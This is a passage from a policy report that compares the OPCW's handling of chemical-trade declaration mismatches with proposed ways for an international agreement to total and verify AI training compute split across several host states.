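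Another likely reason is that correcting a declaration leaves the method behind it unchanged. If a government adds the missing 1.4 tonnes to last year's total but keeps its cut-off for each company, the same gap can reappear next year. A government may also see little reason to spend money on a better system if the only consequence of a discrepancy is a letter from the secretariat.

The published rates from 2017 onwards show that most of the problem remained after the two Conference decisions and the new customs codes. Because these figures all come after the measures, they cannot show what the rate would have been without them, so they are not evidence that the measures failed.

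### Discrepancies and diversion

These mismatches are not evidence that governments or companies are diverting chemicals to weapons. All the worked examples in the OPCW's guidance have innocent explanations, and in many cases no chemical is missing. The importer's figure may also be the higher one, as in the 1.2-tonne example, whereas theft in transit would normally make it lower.

A single discrepancy is also weak evidence of diversion, because discrepancies are so common. Suppose that diversion always produced a discrepancy, and that 70% of honest transfers above the threshold produced one too. Finding a discrepancy would then multiply the odds of diversion by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. Odds of one in a thousand would become about one in 700. If better bookkeeping cut the honest discrepancy rate to 5%, the same finding would multiply the odds by 20.

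Chemicals can be diverted without creating a discrepancy. A thief could take 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from a large shipment without pushing the gap between the two declarations over 30 tonnes. A government that wanted the chemical for weapons could import it openly, declare the correct amount and misuse it afterwards. The importer's and exporter's figures would still agree, because they cover only what crossed the border.

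## What the OPCW does about a mismatch

When the OPCW's secretariat finds a transfer discrepancy, it writes to both governments and asks them to explain it. The governments do nearly all the checking, and inspectors do not normally get involved.

### The yearly letter

The letters are about old trade. States have until the end of March to declare the previous year's imports and exports, so a shipment from early January can be nearly 15 months old by the deadline. In 2024, 26 of the 102 states that declared their past activities missed the deadline, according to the OPCW.

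The OPCW's handbook contains a sample letter with made-up country codes. Suppose the importer is Chile, the exporters are Spain and Japan, and the chemical is triethanolamine, whose registry number is 102-71-6. Chile's letter would include this table:

| Quantity exported (tonnes) | Exporter | Chemical | Importer | Quantity imported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | Spain | 102-71-6 | Chile | 100.0 |
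| 40.0 | Japan | 102-71-6 | Chile | |

The blank means Chile declared no import from Japan. The gaps are 80 tonnes with Spain and 40 tonnes with Japan, both above the 30-tonne threshold for this chemical.

A state's letter lists only its own discrepancies. Spain and Japan each see their own discrepancy with Chile but not the other's, so of the three governments, only Chile can notice that the two might be connected.

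The secretariat also gives each discrepancy a unique identification key. Chilean and Japanese officials can quote the key in an ordinary email and look up the chemical and quantities in their own letters. Anyone who intercepts the email learns only that the two governments are discussing a discrepancy. Host states could use a similar key to discuss an AI training run without naming the developer or revealing how much compute the run used.

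### Eight steps to an explanation

The handbook recommends eight steps for resolving a discrepancy. The right-hand column shows how they might work for Chile:

| Step | What the government does | What Chile finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the letter against its own declaration | The letter is correct |
| 2 | Looks for patterns in this letter and earlier ones | Both gaps involve the same chemical, but the amounts differ |
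| 3 | Rechecks the figures it added up | A trader and a factory both reported the same 40-tonne import, so the total from Spain should be 60 tonnes |
| 4 | Compares its figures with customs and licensing records | A 40-tonne shipment came from Japan |
| 5 | Asks the companies to recheck their records | The trader named Spain because the invoice came from there |
| 6 | Consults the other government | Japan confirms the shipment |
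| 7 | If there is still no explanation, tells the secretariat and considers contacting more companies | Not needed |
| 8 | Reports the result and amends its declaration if necessary | Chile corrects both figures |

Two mistakes had hidden each other. Once Chile removes the double count in step 3, the gaps with Spain and Japan are each 40 tonnes, which strongly suggests that they concern the same goods. According to the handbook, real cases can be harder to work out, because related discrepancies may be far apart in a long letter and a single discrepancy may have several causes.

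Governments can skip steps or change their order. For example, if a state declares an export of a chemical to a country that has never traded in it, that country's officials might contact the declaring state straight away. The OPCW also recommends keeping records of how each discrepancy was resolved, since the same one may reappear the next year.

Double counting would be a serious problem for a training run. If a data centre's owner and the company renting its chips both reported the same compute, the host state could count it twice, and no other state's declaration would reveal the mistake.

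### The reply and the amended declaration

Chile replies on a spreadsheet. For each discrepancy, it chooses a cause from a drop-down menu and enters the quantity involved and the corrected total. Under the OPCW's guidance, the next step depends on the cause.

If the cause is a typing error, a misidentified chemical or a wrongly calculated quantity, the government's reply also gives the secretariat permission to amend the declaration. If the government never sent a declaration, it still has to send one. If a shipment left in one year and arrived in the next, neither government changes its declaration, and the secretariat subtracts the shipment from the discrepancies for both years.

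The guidance lists confusion over trading partners under "Other", so Chile would have to amend its declaration separately. It would send a replacement page, preferably with the changed figures underlined, and a cover letter identifying the declaration. The new page would show 40 tonnes from Japan and 20 tonnes from Spain, though Chile could also write the Spanish figure as "<30". If Chile had no other suppliers, its declared total imports would fall from 100 tonnes to 60.

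In an example from the OPCW (2024), an exporter that has named a transit country amends its declaration to list the quantity under the country of final destination.

Spain and Japan have nothing to correct, so they can choose "Not identified", the answer for a government that has found no error. This causes no problem as long as the other government finds the mistake.

### When neither government finds an error

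Suppose instead that each country's records support its own figure, 100 tonnes for Chile and 20 tonnes for Spain. Both governments choose "Not identified", which confirms their original declarations. The secretariat now has two confirmed figures that are 80 tonnes apart.

The handbook recommends that governments tell the secretariat what they have tried. If a state may have missed some trade, it can also hold seminars for traders or ask chambers of commerce which other companies might use the chemical. This can take a long time, so the OPCW suggests sending an interim report first. Neither the handbook's chapter on discrepancies nor the guidance sets out a further step, so the mismatch can remain without anyone deciding which figure is wrong.

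The Convention requires the secretariat to inform the Executive Council, the 41 member states that oversee its work, of doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve with the state concerned. But an unexplained mismatch between declared imports and exports does not necessarily raise such a doubt, since most of the known causes are innocent.

States are also under little pressure to reply quickly. In March 2004 the Council adopted a decision, EC-36/DEC.7, urging states to respond to the secretariat's requests for clarification of declarations within 90 days, either by answering in full or by explaining what they were doing to prepare a full answer. However, the 90-day period applies only to declarations that do not involve other states, so it leaves out transfer discrepancies. The Council noted that it needed to continue work on those.

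The exception may exist because a government can need another country's help to explain a discrepancy. This is not a very strong reason, because an interim answer would have satisfied the 90-day request. Even where the request applies, it is not binding, and the Council specified that the decision created no new obligations.

The Council was firmer about errors that leave the secretariat unable to tell whether it may inspect a plant. If a state has not replied to a question about such an error after 60 days, the secretariat sends a reminder, and after 90 days it informs the Council. The decision provides for neither step when a state ignores a discrepancy letter.

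### Why governments cannot always compare records

The two governments could often explain a discrepancy most quickly by comparing their lists of shipments, but confidentiality rules and national laws can prevent this.

States decide how secret their declarations are, and the secretariat classifies its letters at the highest level that states have given their trade data. The secretariat has pointed out that yearly totals do not necessarily reveal business secrets and encourages states to choose suitable levels. In some countries, the law restricts how officials can process "highly protected" data electronically, which makes the data harder to exchange.

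Quantities can still sometimes reveal a company's secrets. If only one company in a country exports a chemical, the national total is that company's total. The handbook omits the quantities from an example about a flame retardant because they could reveal the product's composition.

States have sometimes answered discrepancy letters by ordinary email or post and disclosed figures that the other government had classified. The OPCW warns that this may breach the Convention's confidentiality rules. A government that explains an unusual cause by email should therefore give only the identification key and not name the other state.

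Some national laws forbid officials from giving trade records to a foreign government, so the handbook suggests ways to help without handing them over. Japan, for example, might tell Chile roughly when a shipment arrived, at which port and by what means of transport. If even that were illegal, Japan could ask its exporter to contact the Chilean buyer, who could then report the shipment to the Chilean authorities.

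If the law allows two governments to exchange the data, the secretariat can relay it between them. States and the secretariat traditionally sent each other classified documents by diplomatic pouch, which could cause delays. In 2014 the secretariat introduced an encrypted alternative, the Secure Information Exchange System. The OPCW (2017) later identified a way for states to use the system to exchange classified information with each other. For example, Chile can send a message to the secretariat, which forwards it to Japan.

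Under revised terms published by the OPCW (2025), the secretariat can also use the system to send discrepancy letters and documents with the highest classification. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), 69 of the Convention's 193 members had registered by April 2026. In 2025, the secretariat sent discrepancy letters through the system to 44 states. The trade figures for 2023 had produced discrepancies for 89 states, so if the number was similar in 2025, about half of the states with discrepancies received their letters this way.

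The relay makes delivery safer and faster. It does not help a government whose law forbids it to share the information.

### How the OPCW chooses sites to inspect

Routine inspections depend on what a site does and how much of a chemical it handles. The Convention sets these inspection thresholds separately from the thresholds for declaring a site:

| Type of site | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
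|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Separate rules | Separate rules | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 4,441 | 137 |

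The amounts for Schedule 2 chemicals cover what a plant produces, processes or consumes in a year, while those for Schedule 3 cover only production. The 200-tonne inspection threshold applies to a site's total production of Schedule 3 chemicals, counting only those that exceed the 30-tonne declaration threshold.

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. It chose the Schedule 3 sites and the sites making other organic chemicals at random, but made selection less likely for some sites that inspectors had already visited under another category. Member states also discussed how to assess risk when choosing Schedule 2 sites. The OPCW does not mention trade mismatches in its account of site selection.

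The OPCW could not send inspectors to investigate every mismatch. If each of the 52 inspections at Schedule 2 and 3 sites in 2024 had dealt with one discrepancy, they would have covered only 9% of the 567 that the secretariat found that year. At that rate of inspection, visiting every eligible Schedule 2 site once would take more than five years. Visiting every Schedule 3 site would take about 37 years, even though Schedule 3 chemicals made up about 98% of the declared trade by weight in the two schedules.

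Inspections do improve declarations in other ways. In 108 of the 200 inspections, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Errors in the declarations also led inspectors to visit three sites that did not qualify for inspection.

A company that only buys and sells chemicals has no plant that its government must declare and the OPCW can routinely inspect, because it does not produce, process or consume them. The Convention's members have also agreed that repackaging a chemical does not count as processing it. A trader could therefore store and repackage hundreds of tonnes of triethanolamine without becoming subject to routine inspection. If the error behind a discrepancy is in a trader's records, the OPCW has to rely on the trader's government to find it.

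### Clarification requests and challenge inspections

A member state that suspects another of breaking the Convention has stronger options under Article IX. It can ask the other state for an explanation, which is due within 10 days. It can also ask through the Executive Council, which must forward the question within 24 hours, and the answer is again due within 10 days. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can ask for more information or have the OPCW's Director-General set up a group of experts. These deadlines are binding, unlike the 90 days in the Council's 2004 decision.

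A state can also request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control, including a trader's warehouse. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it can take steps to protect secrets unrelated to the suspected violation. Inspectors may arrive in the country with as little as 12 hours' notice. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

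A challenge inspection requires a request from another state about possible non-compliance, and no minimum quantity applies. The state could cite a trade discrepancy as part of its evidence, but the OPCW secretariat cannot respond to a mismatch by requesting a challenge inspection itself, unlike the IAEA, which can request special inspections.

No state is publicly known ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has tested whether the procedure works against a government that resists it. The OPCW's report for 2024 records no requests that year, although the secretariat continued to train for such inspections. Like the IAEA, states may be reluctant to make such a serious accusation, and it would be embarrassing if the inspectors found nothing.

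### Syria's declaration

The OPCW has pursued the gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration much harder than ordinary trade mismatches. When Syria joined the Convention in 2013, it had to declare its weapons and the sites where it had developed, made and stored them. As with North Korea's plutonium, no other government had made a declaration to compare with Syria's. In 2014 the secretariat began using a Declaration Assessment Team to look for omissions and inconsistencies.

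By the end of 2024, the secretariat had raised 26 issues and considered seven resolved. Syria had amended its declaration 20 times. The amendments added a weapons production plant, four research and development sites, work on six chemical warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions.

Even regular access did not always produce an explanation. The Executive Council had ordered twice-yearly inspections of two Syrian research sites, with "full and unfettered access" to every building. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of them, in Barzah. When they raised it during a visit six years later, they received no new technical information that would let them close the issue.

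President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024, and the new authorities have been more cooperative. In June 2025, the secretariat transferred the work to a new Office of Special Missions, whose teams have since collected samples, copied documents and interviewed people who worked on the weapons programme. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 others may have been involved. By 24 May 2026, the secretariat had visited more than 20 locations and concluded that Syria might have to declare at least four of them.

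The count had not changed by that date, with seven of the 26 issues resolved and 19 open. About 17 months of contact with the new authorities had uncovered more undeclared weapons but had not closed any of the remaining issues. Evidence had also gone missing, and the Syrian army was investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo that the authorities had reported to the secretariat.

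The secretariat still reports on Syria every month. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists the 157th progress report, dated 26 October 2026.

In November 2026, the OPCW's Director-General told member states that its teams had verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction since 2014. By mid-October, Syria had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme, Jeles (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*. On 26 November, the agency announced that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile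 under the secretariat's verification, according to Shatta (2026) in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

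## What states would declare about AI computing, and what could check it

Nuclear plants weigh what they ship and chemical traders can consult invoices, but nobody can weigh a training run, so a host state would have to declare an estimate of its share. Developers and researchers make such estimates from either the model or the hardware. Both methods use simple multiplication, but one poor assumption can change the result by far more than the fractions of a percent that matter in uranium accounting.

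### Estimating compute from the model

Developers call the numbers that make up a model its parameters. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token, then:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of AI models for particle physics, calls this "the standard approximation".

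Suppose the company in the three-country example trained a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This is the run total from the example, 20% over the limit.

Officials are likely to make large errors if they misunderstand what to multiply. Many large models send each token to only a few of their parts, so only the parameters used for each token should count. If such a model had 600 billion parameters but used 40 billion for each token, an official who entered 600 billion would overstate the compute by a factor of 15. Developers may also train on the same data repeatedly. Five large runs in *Predict before you train* went through their data about 2.8 times, so counting each item once would miss almost two-thirds of the compute.

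### Estimating compute from the hardware

The other method needs no information about the model:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. If the first country's data centre ran 8,000 of them for 18.3 days (1.58 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, its share was:

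8,000 × (1.58 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 5.0 × 10^24 operations

By the earlier rule of thumb, 8,000 chips could do this in about a week. That figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Someone who knew how many chips ran and for how long, but not the number format or the utilisation, could therefore misjudge the amount of computing by a factor of 2.5.

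*Piccolo* (2026), a paper on AI models that make decisions, includes an estimate of this kind. The developers used about 6,300 chip-hours on Alibaba chips. Multiplying by an assumed peak of 123 trillion operations per second gives 2.8 × 10^21 operations. This assumes the chips ran at full speed, but according to the paper, the actual number depends on the speed they achieved. At 40% utilisation, it would be 1.1 × 10^21.

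Utilisation is the hardest term to estimate. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. The range for large training runs is probably much narrower, since about 50% is already common. Even so, a host state that assumed 40% when the true figure was 50% would declare 5.0 × 10^24 operations instead of 6.25 × 10^24. By comparison, Meta found that the time of day changed its chips' output by only 1% to 2% when it trained Llama 3. A declaration based on a data centre's own performance logs could be much more accurate than one based on typical utilisation.

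The two methods can also disagree when both are correct. Chips have limited memory, so repeating a calculation is sometimes faster than storing its result. The model formula counts each distinct operation once, while a counter on the chip would include the repeats. If the chips repeated the whole first pass through the model, they would do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The example run would then total 1.2 × 10^25 operations by the formula and 1.6 × 10^25 by the counter. An agreement would have to specify which method to use, or two host states could declare the same kind of work differently.

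### What counts towards the total

Developers do a lot of computing around a training run, and it isn't always clear what counts as part of the run. The European Union's AI Act uses a cumulative total of the computing meant to improve a model before its release, including pre-training (the main stage of training), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another AI model writes). The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models also treat the total as cumulative.

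The draft agreement defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Using an existing model to generate training data does not change any parameters, so it does not clearly fall within that definition. If a data centre in a fourth country had generated part of the training data, the run would have four host states under the European approach but perhaps only three under the draft.

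Failed training attempts are another problem. *Piccolo* reports chip-hours that cover 647 training attempts but exclude evaluation, data synthesis and some later training. A secretariat could treat the attempts as 647 small runs or one larger one. If it counted only the attempt that produced the final model, the total could be a small fraction of the computing the developer used.

Existing disclosure standards were not designed for checking a limit. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their models, quotes guidance from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on openness. Under that guidance, companies should report the compute of the final training run to one significant figure. A run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20% over the limit, would therefore be reported as 1 × 10^25, exactly at the limit.

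Declarations also need a rule for number formats. The draft counts either the operations in the format the chips used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by using 8-bit numbers.

### What existing proposals would have states declare

Three of the more detailed proposals ask for information about both the hardware and its use:

| Proposal | Hardware | Use |
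|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Who owns large clusters of AI chips | Models, data, training code and hardware utilisation |
| Scher and Thiergart | Where AI chips are | A register of what each data centre's chips have done |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, updated every 90 days | Code, data and estimated total compute for each run above 10^22 FLOP, before it starts |

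Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use partly because those of use are more sensitive. A rival could profit directly from a company's model or algorithms, but would gain less from knowing where its data centres are. Even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. For declarations of use, Baker and colleagues propose secure computers that would run agreed tests on the confidential material and release only a small amount of information, such as whether the material passed.

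None of the three explains how to total the computing used in a training run that crosses borders. Under Article IV of the draft agreement, each state reports runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". If an American company did part of a run on chips rented in Japan, the United States might report the whole run, Japan might report its share, or both might report. The article doesn't specify which state should report, or how to avoid counting the Japanese share twice. It also requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run in person at "the training facility", wording that refers to a single site.

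Baker and colleagues address a related problem, in which a developer could split a prohibited amount of computing between declared and undeclared activities, keeping each part below the threshold. They suggest halving the threshold for each part. The same reasoning could apply to host states, but for a run split across ten countries, the threshold would have to be a tenth of the limit or less just to ensure that at least one country had to declare something.

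Work from 2026 has not filled the gap. *How to Catch a GPU* sorts the policies in eight proposals into categories. Five of the proposals include reporting of compute use, and seven include a register of chip locations, but no category covers combining different states' reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that rules in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own figures, and that none of the three has set up an independent way to verify those figures or to detect training spread "across reporting boundaries".

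The closest thing to a method for calculating a training run's total compute is a hardware design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to issue receipts for the operations behind each intermediate result. An auditor could trace the receipts from the finished model back to its random starting point and add them up. The tracking has to be detailed, because the same work could otherwise appear in more than one chain of receipts.

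A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds a log of all data entering the cluster from outside, because that data may itself be the product of earlier computing. The log would identify each unknown source by a 32-byte digital fingerprint, so the fingerprints for a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes.

This design adds up compute chip by chip. The receipts would follow the model across borders, so the total would be the same whether the chips were in one country or three. But every chip in the training run would need the device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering, including this design, among the mechanisms that still need research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Until the device is widely deployed, a secretariat would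 have to add up states' declarations.

### Why a missing share would not show

When an importer fails to declare a chemical, the exporter's declaration reveals the omission. Only the host state declares its share of a training run, so no second figure would reveal that it was missing. Suppose the third country in the example declares nothing. The secretariat would add the other two countries' figures, 5 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24, and get 9 × 10^24, which is 10% below the limit. Both declarations are correct, and together they look like a complete and lawful run in two countries, so the secretariat would see no discrepancy to ask about.

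The omission might have an innocent cause, such as a missed deadline or a high reporting cut-off for data centres. A missing share always makes the total too low, so the declared total could fall below a limit that the true total exceeds. Adding more host states creates more opportunities for omissions but no new comparisons.

The computing never crosses a border, but the developer's instructions and payments, the factory's chips, and the data that sites exchange during training do. Each of these transfers involves at least two parties, so each might provide the second report that is missing for a host state's share of the computing.

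### The developer's account of the whole run

The developer is the obvious source, since it has to coordinate the sites. Kryś and colleagues explain that developers often train several copies of a model at once. Each copy learns from a different part of the data, and the copies then synchronise. If each site in the example trained its own copies, the developer could work out a site's share from the tokens it processed. The third country's 3 × 10^24 operations would correspond to 2.5 trillion tokens:

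6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 operations

If the developer gave the secretariat this breakdown for all three sites, the secretariat could match each line with a host state's declaration, much as the IAEA matches exports with imports. The third country's missing declaration would appear as a gap of 3 × 10^24. For ambiguous findings like this, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification and then, if necessary, conducting a focused investigation, which is roughly what the IAEA does.

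The comparison is much less useful if both figures come from the same source. A host state might declare whatever computing total the developer gave it. The two reports would then agree even if that total was wrong, just as a reactor's records would match the shipper's if the reactor copied the shipper's weights. It would be better for the host state to calculate its figure from the data centre's chip-hours and for the developer to calculate its own from the number of tokens processed.

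Independent figures would not match exactly. If the first country assumed 50% utilisation for its 3.5 million chip-hours when the real figure was 40%, it would declare 6.25 × 10^24, compared with the developer's 5 × 10^24. A discrepancy threshold would have to allow for such errors.

The developer could falsify its account, with or without its own government's help. This would matter less if the host states were honest, because a site the developer left out would still appear in a host state's declaration. But a developer and a friendly host state might both want the total to stay below the limit, and if they left out the same site, their records would agree. Comparing the developer's account with the states' declarations is therefore a good way to find mistakes and one-sided omissions, but not collusion.

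It would also reveal where the developer trains its models and how it divides the work. Developers sometimes keep this secret. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, but that the exact distances between the sites are not public. The developer could at least report the operations for each site without separately giving the model's size or the number of tokens.

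Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as training in which volunteers contribute chips and no central organisation coordinates the work. There may be nobody who can account for the whole of such a run. The startups that have trained models across continents still kept some central control. Their models had about 10 billion parameters and performed worse than others of similar size.

### Cloud sellers' and buyers' records

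Many developers rent chips from cloud companies. The cloud company records what it supplied and the developer records what it paid for, so a rental is the closest thing in AI training to a shipment of uranium or triethanolamine. If the first country's data centre billed the developer for 3.5 million chip-hours, the developer should have an invoice for the same amount.

This check could begin soon because cloud companies already keep the records. Their billing and technical data cover the type and number of chips, the hours used, the power drawn and the network traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates this source as deployable now.

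Buyer and seller would, however, be comparing chip-hours rather than operations. Matching figures would confirm how long the developer rented the chips, but someone would still have to estimate the chips' utilisation to work out how many operations they performed. The developer might also have used some of the hours to run finished models for customers. Software can help distinguish this from training. In one set of tests, it used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The accuracy falls when a developer spreads its training across several cloud companies, which is the case that matters most here.

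Each company also sees only its own customers. To find a run's total, the secretariat would have to know that an account with a Japanese company and one with a Canadian company belonged to the same developer. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and who owns them, as banks do. An American executive order of 2023 provided for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

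The buyer or seller of computing could alter its own billing records, but both would have to do so for the change to go unnoticed. This check isn't available when a developer owns its data centres, because there is no sale and perhaps no independent record. Billing data therefore don't cover these sites, where an independent check would be most useful.

The records expose business relationships, prices and spare capacity, but not necessarily the model. The same paper describes a proposal in which a cloud company would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

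### Chip inventories

A chip can't exceed its peak speed, so the number of chips in a country sets an upper bound on the computing there. When chips move between countries, both states have records of the transfer. Under the draft agreement, a state must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving states must both coordinate with the secretariat on routing, custody and receipt. A state that left a shipment off its register would have to explain why the sender had reported it.

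The bound is loose, though. At the draft's assumed speed, one H100 does about 7.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so about 390 chips could do the third country's entire share. An inventory of only 100 chips would show that the country could not have done the work in that time, but an inventory of 10,000 would show almost nothing on its own.

Inspectors could narrow the bound by subtracting the chip time that declared work accounts for. The 390 chips are 3.9% of 10,000, so the country would have to account for more than 96% of its chip time to rule out a missing share of this size. With 100,000 chips, it would have to account for more than 99.6%.

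Even an honest operator would find that standard hard to meet. One method in Baker and colleagues calculates how many chip-hours the declared operations should have taken at an efficient utilisation. Suppose inspectors assume 50% utilisation but the chips averaged 40%. The declared work would then explain only 80% of the chip-hours, leaving 20% unexplained even if the operator had declared all its work. For the country with 10,000 chips, that gap is about five times the amount in question.

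Baker and colleagues suggest giving operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, or comparing power-use patterns with those the declared work should produce. Someone would first have to learn what those patterns look like on each kind of chip. For now, inventories are more useful for deciding which countries to question than for checking their answers.

Public inventories are also organised more by owner than by location. *How to Catch a GPU* cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips, though it searched only large sites. An American company's chips may be in Norway or Malaysia, so knowing who owns the chips is not enough to determine which state hosts them.

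A government could falsify its own register, but a large omission would be hard to reconcile with chipmakers' sales records. The main secret a register would reveal is where the chips are. Companies might accept disclosing this, but armed forces may not want to reveal which of their sites have AI chips.

### Data exchanged between sites

Copies of a model at different sites have to synchronise, so the sites must send each other data, and both can log the traffic. If a site in the first country regularly exchanged large amounts of data with an undeclared site in the third, its log could reveal that site's existence. Of the candidate checks, these logs link the sites of a training run most directly.

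The logs would be much less useful for measuring how much computing each site had done. In the example, a full set of updates at two bytes per parameter would take up 400 gigabytes whether the site had processed one billion tokens or ten billion since the last exchange. A secretariat could use the traffic to decide which declarations belonged together, but it would need another source for the amount of computing.

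Traffic between sites is also becoming a weaker sign of a shared training run. Kryś and colleagues describe newer training methods that cut this communication, often by a factor of up to 500. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over ordinary internet connections synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Ordinary business traffic can also be large and regular, so a suspicious pattern would justify asking a question but would not prove that the sites were training a model together.

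Either site's operator could alter its log, and the cloud or network companies that carry the traffic could alter theirs. Using these records would require competitors in different countries to share the volumes and internet addresses of their customers' traffic. Kryś and colleagues think detection would be difficult without this sharing.

More intrusive equipment could recover more information. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. That data could reveal the model itself, so the analysis would have to run on computers that both sides trusted.

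Scher and Thiergart suggest reducing the number of sites that need such attention. Inspectors could limit how much data passes between a group of, say, 128 chips and the outside world. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but it could not efficiently join a training run elsewhere. A secretariat that trusted the limit would not need to match that group's traffic with anyone else's.

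### Is computing too general and too dispersed to count?

A sceptic could accept these checks in principle but still doubt that anyone can account for computing. Plutonium has few uses, whereas the same AI chips can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. Computing is also easy to divide among sites, and the significance of a given amount changes as training methods improve.

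*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Chips may spread too widely for anyone to locate, especially if smugglers move them without formal records. Governments may keep chips in military sites that they will not open. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling, and estimates of the rate range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years. Host states would then have to declare much smaller pieces of work for the total to be meaningful.

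The objection that chips have many uses can be answered fairly well, starting with the fact that general-purpose chips can still be counted. Baker and colleagues compare computing with the other things developers need, including data, algorithms, staff and electricity. High-end AI chips are probably the least intrusive of these inputs to track, because they are more specialised than electricity and much bulkier than data or algorithms. Operators could also move scientific work to ordinary processors or let inspectors verify it separately, though both options have drawbacks.

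The objection about dispersal is harder to answer, and the answer depends on the size of the limit. Barnett acknowledges that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chip capacity, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues add that the new methods let developers train on scattered chips but do not reduce the number of operations required. A secretariat might therefore need reports from only a few countries and companies for a run near today's frontier.

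The sceptics have the better case at lower limits. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that as violations require less compute, finding undeclared facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand is about 25 times the number of chips the third country would need to complete its share in 90 days. Any of these records could also fail against a state determined to deceive.

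But a secretariat can add up the runs that states are willing to declare without finding every chip in the world. For that task, the developer's account seems the best place to start, with cloud records as a check on rented chips. The developer's account covers a whole run, cloud records cover a whole purchase, and neither requires new hardware.

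## A worked total for a run in three states

This example uses invented figures to apply the arms-control tools to a developer that trains one model in three host states, A, B and C. The limit is 10 units, where one unit is 10^24 operations. The host states declare 4.2, 3.6 and 2.1 units, which add up to 9.9, just inside the limit. The developer also sends the secretariat a figure for each site. These figures are 4.2, 3.5 and 2.9, which add up to 10.6, over the limit.

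Assume that each of the six figures has a standard error (the standard deviation of its likely error) of 8%, and that the errors are independent. Host states could probably get errors this small only by using data-centre logs rather than assuming typical utilisation.

### Matching the declarations

Before adding anything up, the secretariat has to know that the three declarations concern the same run. The developer therefore registers the run, receives an identifier and passes the identifier to every data centre it uses. Each data centre gives it to its government, which copies it into the declaration. If an official in C mistyped the identifier, the secretariat would have a developer's figure for C with no matching declaration, and a 2.1-unit declaration for a run that nobody had registered. Staff could probably connect the two by hand, as the IAEA's staff do with misnamed batches.

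The declarations also need common start and end dates. Otherwise, one state might include failed early attempts while another counts only the attempt that succeeded.

Each operation must belong to exactly one host state, and the simplest choice is the state where the chip is located. If a company from A rents chips in C, only C declares the work, no matter who owns or pays for the chips.

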